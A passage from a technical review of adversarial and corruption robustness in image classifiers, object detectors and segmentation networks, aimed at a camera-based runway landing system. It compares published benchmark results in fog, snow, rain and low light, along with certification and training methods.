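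Adversarially trained models did better on video, which is closer to what a cockpit camera produces. Taori and colleagues used two video datasets and scored each model on its worst frame in each group of near-identical neighbouring frames. The adversarially trained models beat the accuracy expected of them by 6.7 points on the first dataset and 4.9 on the second. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were less accurate than the standard version, by 8.5 points on the first and 0.7 on the second. Their answers changed less from frame to frame, but they started from a lower accuracy.

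## Whether adversarial protection holds in bad weather

Most of the corruption tests so far had no attacker, and most of the attack tests used clear images. A landing system could face both problems at once, because an attacker who can alter the image stream can wait for fog. If adversarial protection weakens in degraded images, robust accuracy on clear images would overstate how well the system resists such an attack.

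### The same attack in clear air and in fog

In the earlier fog example, a runway 1,000 m away has only 21 brightness steps of contrast left, and an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 could remove 16 of them. In clear air the contrast is 153 steps, so the same attack could remove only about a tenth of it.

The fog equation turns this into a general rule. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the foggy image, the result is

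J·t + A(1 − t) + δ = (J + δ/t)·t + A(1 − t)

Adding δ to the foggy image has the same effect as changing the clear scene J by δ/t, so fog multiplies the attacker's effective budget by 1/t. A budget of 8/255 is equivalent to 14/255 on the clear scene at 280 m, 22/255 at 500 m and 59/255 at 1,000 m. Training at 8/255 does not cover changes as large as 59/255.

Running dehazing software before the network wouldn't remove this advantage, because restoring the image's contrast amplifies the perturbation by the same factor. The advantage applies only to perturbations added after the camera has captured the image, because fog weakens a pattern painted on the runway as much as the runway's own markings.

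### Robust accuracy on degraded images

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of this kind. They attacked 706 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained, on images that differ from the training data. The images came from the 15 benchmark corruptions at five severities and from four variant datasets each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs and artistic renditions. The attack could alter each image up to the usual limit in security tests, on top of any corruption. AutoAttack would have been too slow for 80 evaluations per network, so they used a faster attack whose results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

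When images were corrupted, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks, 20 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 attacks and 27 points for ImageNet networks. The CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks lost an average of 30 points in fog and 32 in low contrast, but only 8 to 12 under the three types of noise. So protection against attacks weakens most in the conditions where adversarial training also most reduces ordinary accuracy.

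Part of the fall is simply lost accuracy, because a network that misclassifies a foggy image without an attack can't be right under one. Dividing robust accuracy by accuracy without an attack gives a rough way to separate the two. The last column shows the share of correct answers that the attack overturned, first on ordinary images and then on changed ones (all figures in percent):

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Correct answers overturned |
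|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best L∞ network | 93.2 → 76.0 | 70.7 → 44.4 | 24 → 42 |
| CIFAR-10, best L2 network | 95.5 → 80.0 | 85.0 → 60.8 | 11 → 24 |
| ImageNet, best network (Swin-L) | 78.9 → 45.8 | 59.8 → 23.6 | 24 → 49 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 65.0 → 28.4 | 32.0 → 9.2 | 51 → 68 |

For the best networks, the attack succeeds roughly twice as often on changed images, even counting only the images that the network classifies correctly without the attack. These figures do not isolate the effect of weather. The variant datasets make up half of each average, and one of the ImageNet variants consists of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them.

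Li and colleagues also report that the most robust networks lose the most robustness, but this is true only in percentage points, not as a share of each network's initial robustness. On CIFAR-10, the best L∞ network loses 26 points, or 37% of its initial robustness, while the weakest one in their main comparison loses 18 points, or 42%. Their finding is therefore not a reason to choose a less robust network.

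Robust accuracy on ordinary images predicts robust accuracy on changed ones very well for most kinds of change, but less well for some, including fog, contrast and noise. On ImageNet, ten extra points of robust accuracy on ordinary images bring only about one extra point in fog. Li and colleagues extended the overall trend and predicted that an ImageNet network with perfect robustness on ordinary images would have only 43% robust accuracy on changed ones. That is a long extrapolation from a best score of 60%. The weak relationship in fog, however, was measured on existing networks, so a manufacturer can't establish protection in fog by testing on clear images.

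Training for corruptions alone doesn't protect against adversarial attacks. Li and colleagues tested two networks from the top of the RobustBench corruption leaderboard, one of them by Kireev and colleagues. Both were at least 80% accurate on the changed CIFAR-10 images, but under adversarial attack their accuracy was 1% or less even on unchanged images.

Combining the two kinds of training can also reduce robust accuracy. AutoAugment gave the best fog accuracy in Yin and colleagues' comparison, but networks that combined it with adversarial training consistently lost an unusual amount of robust accuracy under noise. Another network lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, about five times the average, although three others trained by the same method had no such drop. Li and colleagues did not find the cause. A developer would have to attack the finished network in each weather condition, because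 results for the training method may not apply to that network.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) report more encouraging results in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on several types of image at a budget of 2/255, then attacked them on a type absent from training. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, robust accuracy fell from 76.0% on familiar types to 56.7% on the new one. A standard network scored below 2% on both, so adversarial training kept much of its protection on the new type.

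On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, robust accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.0% at new locations. Accuracy without an attack also fell, from 71.6% to 27.5%, but the attack overturned about 86% of the remaining correct answers, compared with 26% at familiar locations. TerraIncognita is probably the better comparison for a runway network, since the objects stay the same while the background and light change. Alhamoud and colleagues also found that visual similarity between the training and test images poorly predicted how much robustness carried over, so a developer can't judge from the look of a foggy image whether the protection will hold.

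### Randomized smoothing and the average certified radius

All these figures come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. Randomized smoothing replaces the attack with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to a classifier as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
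2. Classify every copy and take the most common answer. If no answer is clearly ahead, abstain.
3. Use the share p of copies that received the winning answer to calculate a certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

No perturbation with an L2 length below R can change the winning answer. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.58 if 99% of the copies agree, 0.21 if 80% agree and zero if only half do. Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat decision boundary gives the same numbers, but the guarantee here holds for a boundary of any shape because a flat one is the worst case.

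The true value of p is unknown, so the method uses a cautious estimate from the sample, and the guarantee holds with high probability but not with certainty. Sampling also limits the radius to at most about 4σ, according to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

The average certified radius summarizes a whole test set:

ACR = (1/n) × sum over i of R(xᵢ) · 1[answer for xᵢ is correct]

The last factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so errors count as a radius of zero. When *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* raised σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10, the average radius among correct answers grew from 0.34 to 1.80. But with errors included, the average peaked at around 0.5 and then fell to 0.32, because heavy noise made the network wrong more often.

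*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against relying on average certified radius. One weakness is that an average of 0.2 could mean either that every image has a radius of 0.2 or that a third have a radius of 0.6 and the rest have no protection.

### Certified radius on corrupted images

Sun, Mehra and colleagues, in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, measured how the average certified radius changes when the test images are already corrupted. They compared three ways of training the underlying classifier. One uses only Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv adds adversarial training, and MACER adds a term to the loss that rewards larger radii. They sorted the 15 benchmark corruptions into three groups:

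- High frequency: the three noise corruptions, pixelation and JPEG.
- Middle frequency: the four blurs and elastic distortion.
- Low frequency: brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, SmoothAdv and MACER had larger radii than training on noise alone. But all three methods did much worse on low-frequency corruptions, with falls of up to 54% from clean images to the highest severity. These are the average radii for training on noise alone, over all severities:

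| Dataset | Clean | High frequency | Middle frequency | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.238 | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.131 |
| ImageNet | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |

Low-frequency corruptions reduce the certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet, so the loss is again greater on the larger photographs. The remaining ImageNet radius of 0.155, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, allows each colour value to change by about 0.1 brightness steps, compared with 0.4 on clean images. An earlier version of the paper, *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), concludes that this weakness makes the models unfit for real-world use.

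The smoothing noise may explain much of the loss. The ImageNet tests used σ = 0.5, or about 128 brightness steps, far more than the contrast dense fog leaves in an image. Noise this strong could hide an object that was still visible in the fog.

Sun and colleagues argue that the corruptions are not too difficult, because networks trained for corruption robustness stay accurate on all three groups. However, this doesn't show how much of the fall is lost protection. Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise lowers accuracy in fog, and since every wrong answer counts as zero in the average, lower accuracy could explain part of the fall.

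They also repeated the Fourier heat map with certified radius in place of error rate, and again found the weakness at low and middle frequencies. It also appeared with a different kind of certificate, which tracks the range of values each layer can produce. So the weakness isn't limited to CIFAR-10-C or to randomized smoothing.

### Attempts to restore the radius

Sun and colleagues' main remedy, FourierMix, is a form of data augmentation that changes all frequencies in similar proportion. It converts a training image into waves, randomly rescales each wave's strength and shifts its position, and converts the result back into an image. It then blends this with the original and with rotated or otherwise distorted copies, much as AugMix does. An added consistency term penalizes the network in two cases: when its predictions differ between noisy copies of one augmented image, and when they differ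 between augmented versions of the same original. The table shows average certified radii:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, low frequency | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C, low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.600 | 0.155 |
| Noise, simpler consistency term | 0.535 | 0.346 | 0.736 | 0.220 |
| AugMix, two-level consistency term | 0.520 | 0.369 | 0.727 | 0.234 |
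| FourierMix, two-level consistency term | 0.535 | 0.384 | 0.750 | 0.239 |

The gains come mostly from the consistency terms. Over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, noise with the simpler consistency term raised the average radius from 0.256 to 0.395, and FourierMix with the two-level term reached only 0.397. The remedies also raised the radius on clean images, so the gap between clear and bad weather barely narrowed. On ImageNet, the low-frequency loss fell only from 74% to 68%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that closing this gap is an open problem. They also tried test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network to the corrupted images as they arrive, and found it ineffective with certified defences.

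*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) trains the network to rely on features that cause the label instead of spurious ones. When the label is "runway", the surrounding grass would be a spurious feature. This training might help when snow covers the grass, but it wouldn't restore contrast lost to fog.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers a ball around the image the system received. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing can certify only an L2 ball. If the received image is foggy, the ball contains slightly altered versions of the foggy image but not the clear one.

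In the 1,000 m example, fog brightens the asphalt by 154 steps, which is an L2 change of about 21 over a patch of just 20 × 20 pixels. The largest radius available with σ = 0.25 is about 1, so no certificate of this kind can extend from the clear runway image to the foggy one.

A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. Suppose fog hides the runway so well that a smoothed classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "no runway". With σ = 0.25, it gets a radius of 0.58, which guarantees that no smaller perturbation will change the wrong answer. A laboratory test would count this radius as zero because the answer doesn't match the correct label. The system has no correct label in flight, so it should not treat a large radius as a sign that the weather is within its limits.

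Some certificates cover degradations directly. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies predictions against transformations such as zoom blur, with a radius that measures the transformation's strength rather than the pixel change. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns a compact description of how corruptions alter CIFAR-10 images and certifies predictions within a set radius in that description. A radius of 3.9 covers most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression in the data. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowered accuracy on the standard test images.

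Before an aircraft is certified, a developer could use such methods to prove that adding a stated amount of blur or haze to a set of clear test images does not change the network's output. The proof would hold only for haze as the mathematical or learned model represents it, so someone would still have to check that model against real fog. In flight the camera supplies only the degraded image, and a certificate computed for that image cannot establish what the network's output would have been in clear air.

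## Object detectors and segmentation networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, but a landing system also needs a detector or a segmentation network to locate the runway. Few researchers have trained such networks adversarially and then tested them on degraded images, and their results only partly match those from classifiers.

### What changes when a network has to locate things

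A detector's box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box reaches a set threshold. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each category, average precision combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds, across all confidence cut-offs. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over categories. For COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, it also averages over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%, so badly placed boxes lower the score.

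Small objects are harder to locate accurately. For example, if a camera with a 60-degree field of view and images 1,024 pixels wide approaches a runway 45 m wide, the runway is about 7 pixels wide from 6,000 m away. A box that is one pixel too far to the left then has an IoU of about 0.75, which is too low for the stricter thresholds. From 280 m, the runway is about 143 pixels wide, and the same error gives an IoU of 0.99.

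Most detectors and segmentation networks have two parts. The backbone turns the image into features, and the head turns the features into bounding boxes or pixel labels. Developers usually take a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, attach a head and fine-tune the whole network. They can therefore apply adversarial training to the backbone during pretraining or to the whole network during fine-tuning.

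### How much detectors lose

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 benchmark corruptions to three detection datasets. These are the scores of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
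| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The Pascal score uses only the lenient 50% threshold, so it isn't comparable with the COCO and Cityscapes scores. Those two use the same measure and are almost equal on clean images, but on corrupted images the Cityscapes score is a third lower than the COCO score. Cityscapes contains many small objects, which may explain the difference.

A better backbone helped more than a better head. Switching Faster R-CNN from ResNet-50 to the largest backbone tested raised its COCO score by about five points on both clean and corrupted images. A more elaborate head, Cascade R-CNN, gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones, because the head can't recover information the backbone has lost.

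Real night scenes also cause large losses. Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, tested YOLOv3, a fast detector, on several driving datasets. Its mAP at 50% IoU fell from 68.9 by day to 36.5 at night on A\*3D, and from 66.8 to 41.7 on nuScenes, where rain lowered it only to 60.2. Accuracy fell this much even though about a quarter of the A\*3D training images and a tenth of the nuScenes ones were night scenes.

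Newer detectors still lose accuracy in poor conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, and tested them on ACDC's real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Scores fell by up to 62.9% at night. DETR, a transformer-based detector, held up worst overall, keeping 69% of its clear-weather score on average. Some of the loss may come from other differences between the two datasets. The night set also contains only 22 trucks and 57 buses, and the average weights all four categories equally, so a few dozen vehicles can change the result a lot. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR all lose accuracy as artificial corruption of COCO images becomes more severe.

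### Attacks and corruptions compared across models

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* has the largest set of results on whether models that resist attacks also resist corruptions, with 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors. It tests the segmentation models with PGD and two attacks adapted to pixel-by-pixel labels. It tests the detectors with PGD and two simpler gradient attacks, and also with 3D corruptions that account for distance. The main comparison uses each model's worst score under the stronger attacks and its worst score under the corruptions at severity 3.

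For detectors, the benchmark found no correlation between adversarial robustness and corruption robustness, but this is weak evidence that they are unrelated. Detectors failed almost completely on 3D fog and two kinds of 3D motion blur, so their worst corruption scores were all very low and varied little. This makes conclusions difficult, according to the paper, although average scores led to the same findings. Clean accuracy, by contrast, had a strong positive correlation with corruption robustness.

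An L∞ attack at 8/255 made almost every segmentation model fail, so again there was nothing to compare. For L2 attacks, the paper describes the correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness as strong in its summary, positive but not strong in its main text, and not high in its appendix. It would be unwise to assume more than a weak link.

Even a clear correlation across models would not show what adversarial training does to any one of them, because the models differ in architecture, size and training data, and any of those could affect both scores. In Kireev and colleagues' classifier experiments, corruption accuracy rose and then fell as the L2 budget grew, while protection against large attacks normally keeps growing. A sample of those networks could therefore show a positive or a negative correlation, depending on which budgets it included.

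The benchmark paper collects some robustness results for adversarially trained segmentation networks, but only for attacks. One method raised PSPNet's average IoU between predicted and true regions from 0.1% to 23.0% under a strong attack at 8/255, while lowering it only from 76.9% to 76.0% on clean images. So adversarial training can give a segmentation network some protection against attacks with little loss on clean images. These results don't show whether it changes performance in fog.

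Work on overhead imagery has a similar gap. A literature search found no experiment that trained an overhead-image detector adversarially and measured the effect on its robustness to weather. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) benchmarks both natural and adversarial robustness on remote-sensing images. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) adds two corruption benchmarks but omits adversarial attacks because corruptions are more common in real data.

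### Robust backbones after fine-tuning

Using a robust backbone would be the least compute-intensive way to apply adversarial training to a detector, because suitable ImageNet networks are already public. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports that adversarially trained backbones generally give better detection scores than standard ones on ordinary images. The evidence for corrupted images is less encouraging.

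*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) tested backbones from AdvProp, the variant of adversarial training that uses separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images. On one ImageNet classifier, AdvProp had raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered mean corruption error by 6.1. But detectors with AdvProp backbones did about as well as those with standard backbones, and sometimes worse, on both clean and corrupted images, apparently because fine-tuning for up to 300 passes through the COCO training images had erased most of the benefit.

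Freezing the backbone preserves more of it. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained only the heads for COCO detection and for segmentation on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 categories. The table shows the percentage of the clean score that each network lost under noise and weather corruptions:

| Frozen backbone | COCO, noise | COCO, weather | ADE20K, noise | ADE20K, weather |
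|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 36.1 | 17.6 | 49.0 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial noise | 21.9 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 16.4 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 19.1 |
| Swin-T, standard | 18.0 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 14.3 |

The second row uses the learned noise of Rusak and colleagues. Its benefit carried over to noisy images but hardly to weather. Swin-T, a transformer about the size of ResNet-50, had the smallest weather losses without any robustness training. It also did best on both tasks when Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network, which is more common because freezing the backbone usually lowers clean accuracy.

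Yamada and Otani then fine-tuned four ResNet-50 backbones that had been adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. The backbone with the smallest budget was the most robust on ImageNet-C, but after fine-tuning on COCO or ADE20K, it lost the largest share of its score. They conclude that adversarial training of the backbone doesn't help.

The reversal shows that an ImageNet-C score is a poor way to choose a backbone for a detector. It is less convincing as evidence against adversarial training, since the backbones with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their clean score. But a smaller relative loss doesn't necessarily mean a better detector. In the same paper, using a data augmentation method called PRIME during COCO fine-tuning reduced the relative loss from 22.3% to 21.2%, but the score on corrupted images fell from 28.3 to 24.8 because the clean score dropped by five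 points. For a landing system, the score on degraded images matters more than the relative loss.

### Adversarial training of the detector itself

Chen and colleagues had more success when they moved the adversarial examples to the fine-tuning stage. A detector's loss has two parts, one for the category and one for the position of the box:

L_det = L_cls + w · L_loc

Here w sets the weight of the position error. An attack on the sum can be weak, because the two parts often call for conflicting pixel changes. Their method, Det-AdvProp, attacks them separately:

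1. Use the fast gradient sign method to make one image that increases the category loss and another that increases the position loss.
2. Keep whichever image gives the higher total loss.
3. Run the clean image through the main normalization layers and the attacked image through a second set.
4. Update the shared weights using the losses on both images.

Clean and attacked images produce internal values with different means and variances. The separate layers keep attacked images from distorting the statistics that the detector uses in operation. As in AdvProp, the finished network keeps only the main layers, so it is no larger or slower than a standard detector.

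The comparison below includes plain adversarial training, which doesn't separate the statistics. D1 and D3 are two sizes of EfficientDet, the detector family Chen and colleagues used, and COCO-C is COCO with the 15 corruptions. All scores are mAP, and both adversarial methods used a budget of 1/255.

| Training | D1, clean | D1, COCO-C | D3, clean | D3, COCO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2 | 24.4 | 46.8 | 28.8 |
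| Plain adversarial | 38.0 | 24.7 | 45.3 | 29.9 |
| AutoAugment | 40.1 | 25.1 | 47.0 | 29.6 |
| Det-AdvProp | 40.5 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 30.8 |

As with small classifiers, plain adversarial training with a small perturbation budget lowers a detector's clean accuracy somewhat and improves its results on corrupted images, but only by 0.3 to 1.1 points. AutoAugment achieves about the same gain without any attack and with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Det-AdvProp does better than plain adversarial training on both clean and corrupted images, gaining 0.8 to 2.7 points on COCO-C across six detector sizes. It takes about three times as much computation as standard training, but training a standard detector for three times as long brought no improvement on COCO-C.

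Det-AdvProp improved the score on all 15 corruptions, including fog. The largest gains were 4.4 points on Gaussian noise and 4.1 on shot noise. This fits the classifier results, in which AdvProp left fog accuracy almost unchanged while ordinary adversarial training lowered it. However, Chen and colleagues report ordinary adversarial training only as an average over corruptions, so their results don't show whether it lowered the detector's score in fog. They designed Det-AdvProp for accuracy on corrupted and unfamiliar images and report no test under attack, so it may offer little protection against attacks.

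The benefits are also less certain for detecting small objects and locating them accurately, which are what a landing system needs most. On clean images, Det-AdvProp raised the score for small objects in four of the six detectors and lowered it by 0.6 points in the other two. Combined with AutoAugment, it reduced category errors in all six, but position errors grew in the two smallest detectors and barely changed in three of the others. A distant runway is a small object whose position matters more than its category, so a detector could achieve a higher mAP without locating the runway more accurately.

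### Gains and losses on a driving dataset

Kotyan and Vargas (2023), in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*, found much larger effects, both good and bad. They trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K with adversarial contrastive learning. This method trains on clean and attacked images, and adds a loss term that pulls the features of an image and its attacked copy together while pushing the features of different images apart. These are some of their mAP scores, in percent:

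| Condition | Standard | Adversarial contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 43.0 | 47.9 |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 31.1 | 36.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Motion blur | 21.9 | 26.5 |
| Spatter | 32.9 | 45.4 |
| Contrast | 32.1 | 46.1 |
| Fog | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| Snow | 38.1 | 28.0 |

The average rose by 5.6 points, but the clean score rose by 4.9, so much of the gain may reflect a better detector. Plain adversarial training lowered clean scores in Chen and colleagues' tests, which suggests the contrastive term or some other part of the training helped here. Kotyan and Vargas compare only the complete method with standard training, so how much the attacks contributed is unknown. They also don't state the perturbation budget.

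The score fell on only two of the 19 corruptions, fog (by 6 points) and snow (by 10 points). Kotyan and Vargas suggest that fog and snow differ most from the perturbations used in training, and that they can hide small objects completely. Hidden objects can't explain the loss, because the standard detector was tested on the same objects and found more of them.

Adversarial training usually lowered classifiers' accuracy on both fog and low-contrast images. Here the detector's fog score also fell, but its low-contrast score rose by 14 points, almost to the clean level. If the detector had become less sensitive to faint differences, it should have done worse on both. Unlike the contrast corruption, benchmark fog also adds a cloud pattern, which may have lowered the fog score, but the study doesn't test this. An experiment that varied the budget of plain adversarial training and scored fog and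 contrast separately would show whether the training harms detectors in the same way as classifiers.

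## Training directly on weather and lighting changes

Kotyan and Vargas's detector got worse only in fog and snow, which look least like the pixel perturbations used to train it. One response is to have adversarial training search for the worst-case weather instead of the worst-case changes to individual pixels.

### A model of natural variation

Robey, Hassani and Pappas set out this approach in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*. They replace x + δ in the min-max problem with a function G(x, δ), which they call a model of natural variation:

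min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

G takes a clear image x and returns the same scene in different conditions. The parameter δ is a list of numbers that controls those conditions, such as how heavy the snow is, and Δ is the range of values δ may take. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ, where δ has one entry for every value in the image. The paper's weather models need only two to eight numbers. Their output can also differ greatly from x in pixel values, so training is no longer limited to small perturbations.

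Sometimes a developer can write G down. The paper claims that no analytic model exists for weather, but the fog equation is at least a partial exception:

G(J, δ) = J·exp(−βd) + A(1 − exp(−βd)), with δ = (β, A)

This needs the distance d to every pixel, which a flight simulator can supply. Kang and colleagues also built fog and snow attacks by hand. Their snow attack adjusts the intensity and direction of the flakes, and it produced light flakes that did more harm than heavy random snowfall.

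For most weather, Robey and colleagues learn G from two sets of unlabelled images, such as one clear and one snowy, which need not show the same places. An image-translation network called MUNIT learns to split each image into its content and a short code for the conditions, so changing the code changes the snow. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, by Wong and Kolter, instead uses pairs of images of the same scene. Such pairs are harder to collect but show exactly what the weather or lighting changed.

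Once G is ready, one step of model-based adversarial training works like this:

1. Set δ to zero for each image in the batch.
2. Compute G(x, δ), run it through the classifier and calculate the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which means working back through both the classifier and G, and move δ in that direction.
4. Clip δ to the range Δ, and repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
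5. Update the classifier's weights using the loss on G(x, δ) plus a weighted loss on the clean image. G itself does not change.

Two variants need less compute because they skip the gradient search. Model-based robust training draws several random values of δ and keeps the most harmful one, while model-based data augmentation trains on random draws.

### First results on weather and lighting

Robey and colleagues learned G from clear and severity-2 images of CURE-TSR traffic signs, then tested at severities 3 to 5. At severity 5, the worst-of-ten version beat standard training by 9.8 points in snow, 22.6 in haze and 7.9 in rain, even though only the standard network had trained on labelled severity-2 images.

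In a second experiment, without those extra labelled images, norm-bounded adversarial training lowered accuracy in haze from 57.2% to 50.9%, while gradient search over G raised it to 74.6%. The puzzling improvement in haze accuracy from norm-bounded training in the earlier experiment therefore probably depended on having haze in the training images.

The paper also includes real lighting differences, in German traffic-sign photographs sorted by brightness and contrast. Each network learned from one end of the range and faced the other end in the test (accuracy in percent):

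| Change from training to test | Standard | Norm-bounded adversarial | Random draws from G | Gradient search over G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to bright | 40.3 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 64.8 |
| Low to high contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 69.4 | 55.1 |

Both model-based methods beat standard training, but neither is consistently better than the other.

On ImageNet-C, training on random draws from G raised accuracy from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog and from 20.9% to 31.1% in snow. These figures are weaker evidence because the baselines look wrong. AugMix scored about 1% or less on three of the five corruptions, below the 2% expected from guessing among the 50 categories. Its fog score of 29.1% looks plausible, and is higher than the model-based method's.

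### Snow and rain in the 2026 study

In January 2026, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the methods more carefully, again on CURE-TSR, with five training runs for each. They varied the severity of the generated weather during training. In the heaviest snow, models trained at severity 5 scored 76.1% with random draws and 75.8% with gradient search, so the search didn't help. Standard training scored below 70%.

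Rain was different. These are the accuracies at the heaviest level, where standard training scored 57.9%:

| Method | Trained at severity 2 | Trained at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from G | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| Gradient search over G | 70.2 | 62.8 |

G accounts for about two thirds of the best network's gain over standard training, and the worst-case search accounts for the rest. According to the paper's abstract, random draws do not significantly reduce accuracy, but the difference was significant in the paper's own test of the severity-2 networks in rain (4.1 points, p = 0.016).

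Training on milder rain worked better than training on heavy rain, even when the test images had the heaviest rain, perhaps because the generated heavy rain hid so much of each sign that the network had little left to learn from. But in snow, training at severity 5 gained two or three points at the highest test severity. A developer would therefore have to tune the training severity separately for each condition.

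Model-based training also improved calibration. In the heaviest snow and rain, it cut calibration error from over 30% to about 20%, which is still too high for a landing system to rely on the network's confidence.

Gradient search took the longest to train, followed by worst-of-ten sampling, random draws, norm-bounded adversarial training and standard training. Random draws need only one pass through G per image, but they were still slower than norm-bounded training because G is large compared with this study's tiny classifier. With a full-size detector, the extra time spent running G would matter less. None of the methods makes the finished network slower.

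### Adversarial noise and adversarial image-to-image networks

Two other methods search for harmful changes without modeling any particular weather. In one, adversarial noise training, Rusak and colleagues train the classifier against a small noise generator. Unlike PGD, the generator doesn't take the image as input, so it has to find noise that is harmful across images. Half of each training batch is clean, and a fifth contains noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to it.

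The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent. The adversarial noise here can be correlated within patches of up to 3 × 3 pixels. The last two rows add photographs redrawn in random artistic styles to the training data.

| Training | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33 | 38 | 46 | 68 |
| Gaussian noise | 35 | 44 | 44 | 68 |
| Adversarial noise | 39 | 46 | 44 | 69 |
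| Gaussian noise and stylized images | 48 | 49 | 57 | 67 |
| Adversarial noise and stylized images | 48 | 52 | 55 | 68 |

Training with adversarial noise helps with snow and frost, but not with fog. Adding stylized images to the training data improves accuracy in fog, and with those images included, plain Gaussian noise works at least as well as adversarial noise.

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg et al., 2021) presents AdversarialAugment (AdA). AdA takes an existing image-to-image network, such as one that sharpens photographs, and searches for small changes to its weights that make its output images hard to classify. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the change to each layer's weights can be at most 1.5% of those weights' L2 norm. If an output image looks too different from the original, AdA blends the two.

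The paper reports error rates on CIFAR-10-C, which convert to these accuracies in percent. DeepAugment, a related method, alters such networks using hand-written random rules.

| Training | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 | 72.2 | 83.0 | 89.9 |
| L2 adversarial | 84.3 | 83.6 | 66.1 | 88.7 |
| AdA | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 91.5 | 93.5 | 92.8 | 95.1 |
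| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA | 91.5 | 93.3 | 91.3 | 94.8 |

AdA avoids the drop in fog accuracy that norm-bounded adversarial training causes. However, the standard network in the comparison is a weak baseline, with only 91.2% accuracy on clean images. Another network in the comparison, trained with a better general-purpose optimizer and no special augmentation, scored 89.0% in fog.

Adding AdA to the other two methods gave the best average over all 15 corruptions, but it didn't help with weather. On ImageNet, using four image-to-image networks at once also improved the overall average but not weather. Mean corruption error fell from 70.1 to 62.9, mostly by reducing errors on digital corruptions such as pixelation, while the average error on weather stayed at about 45%.

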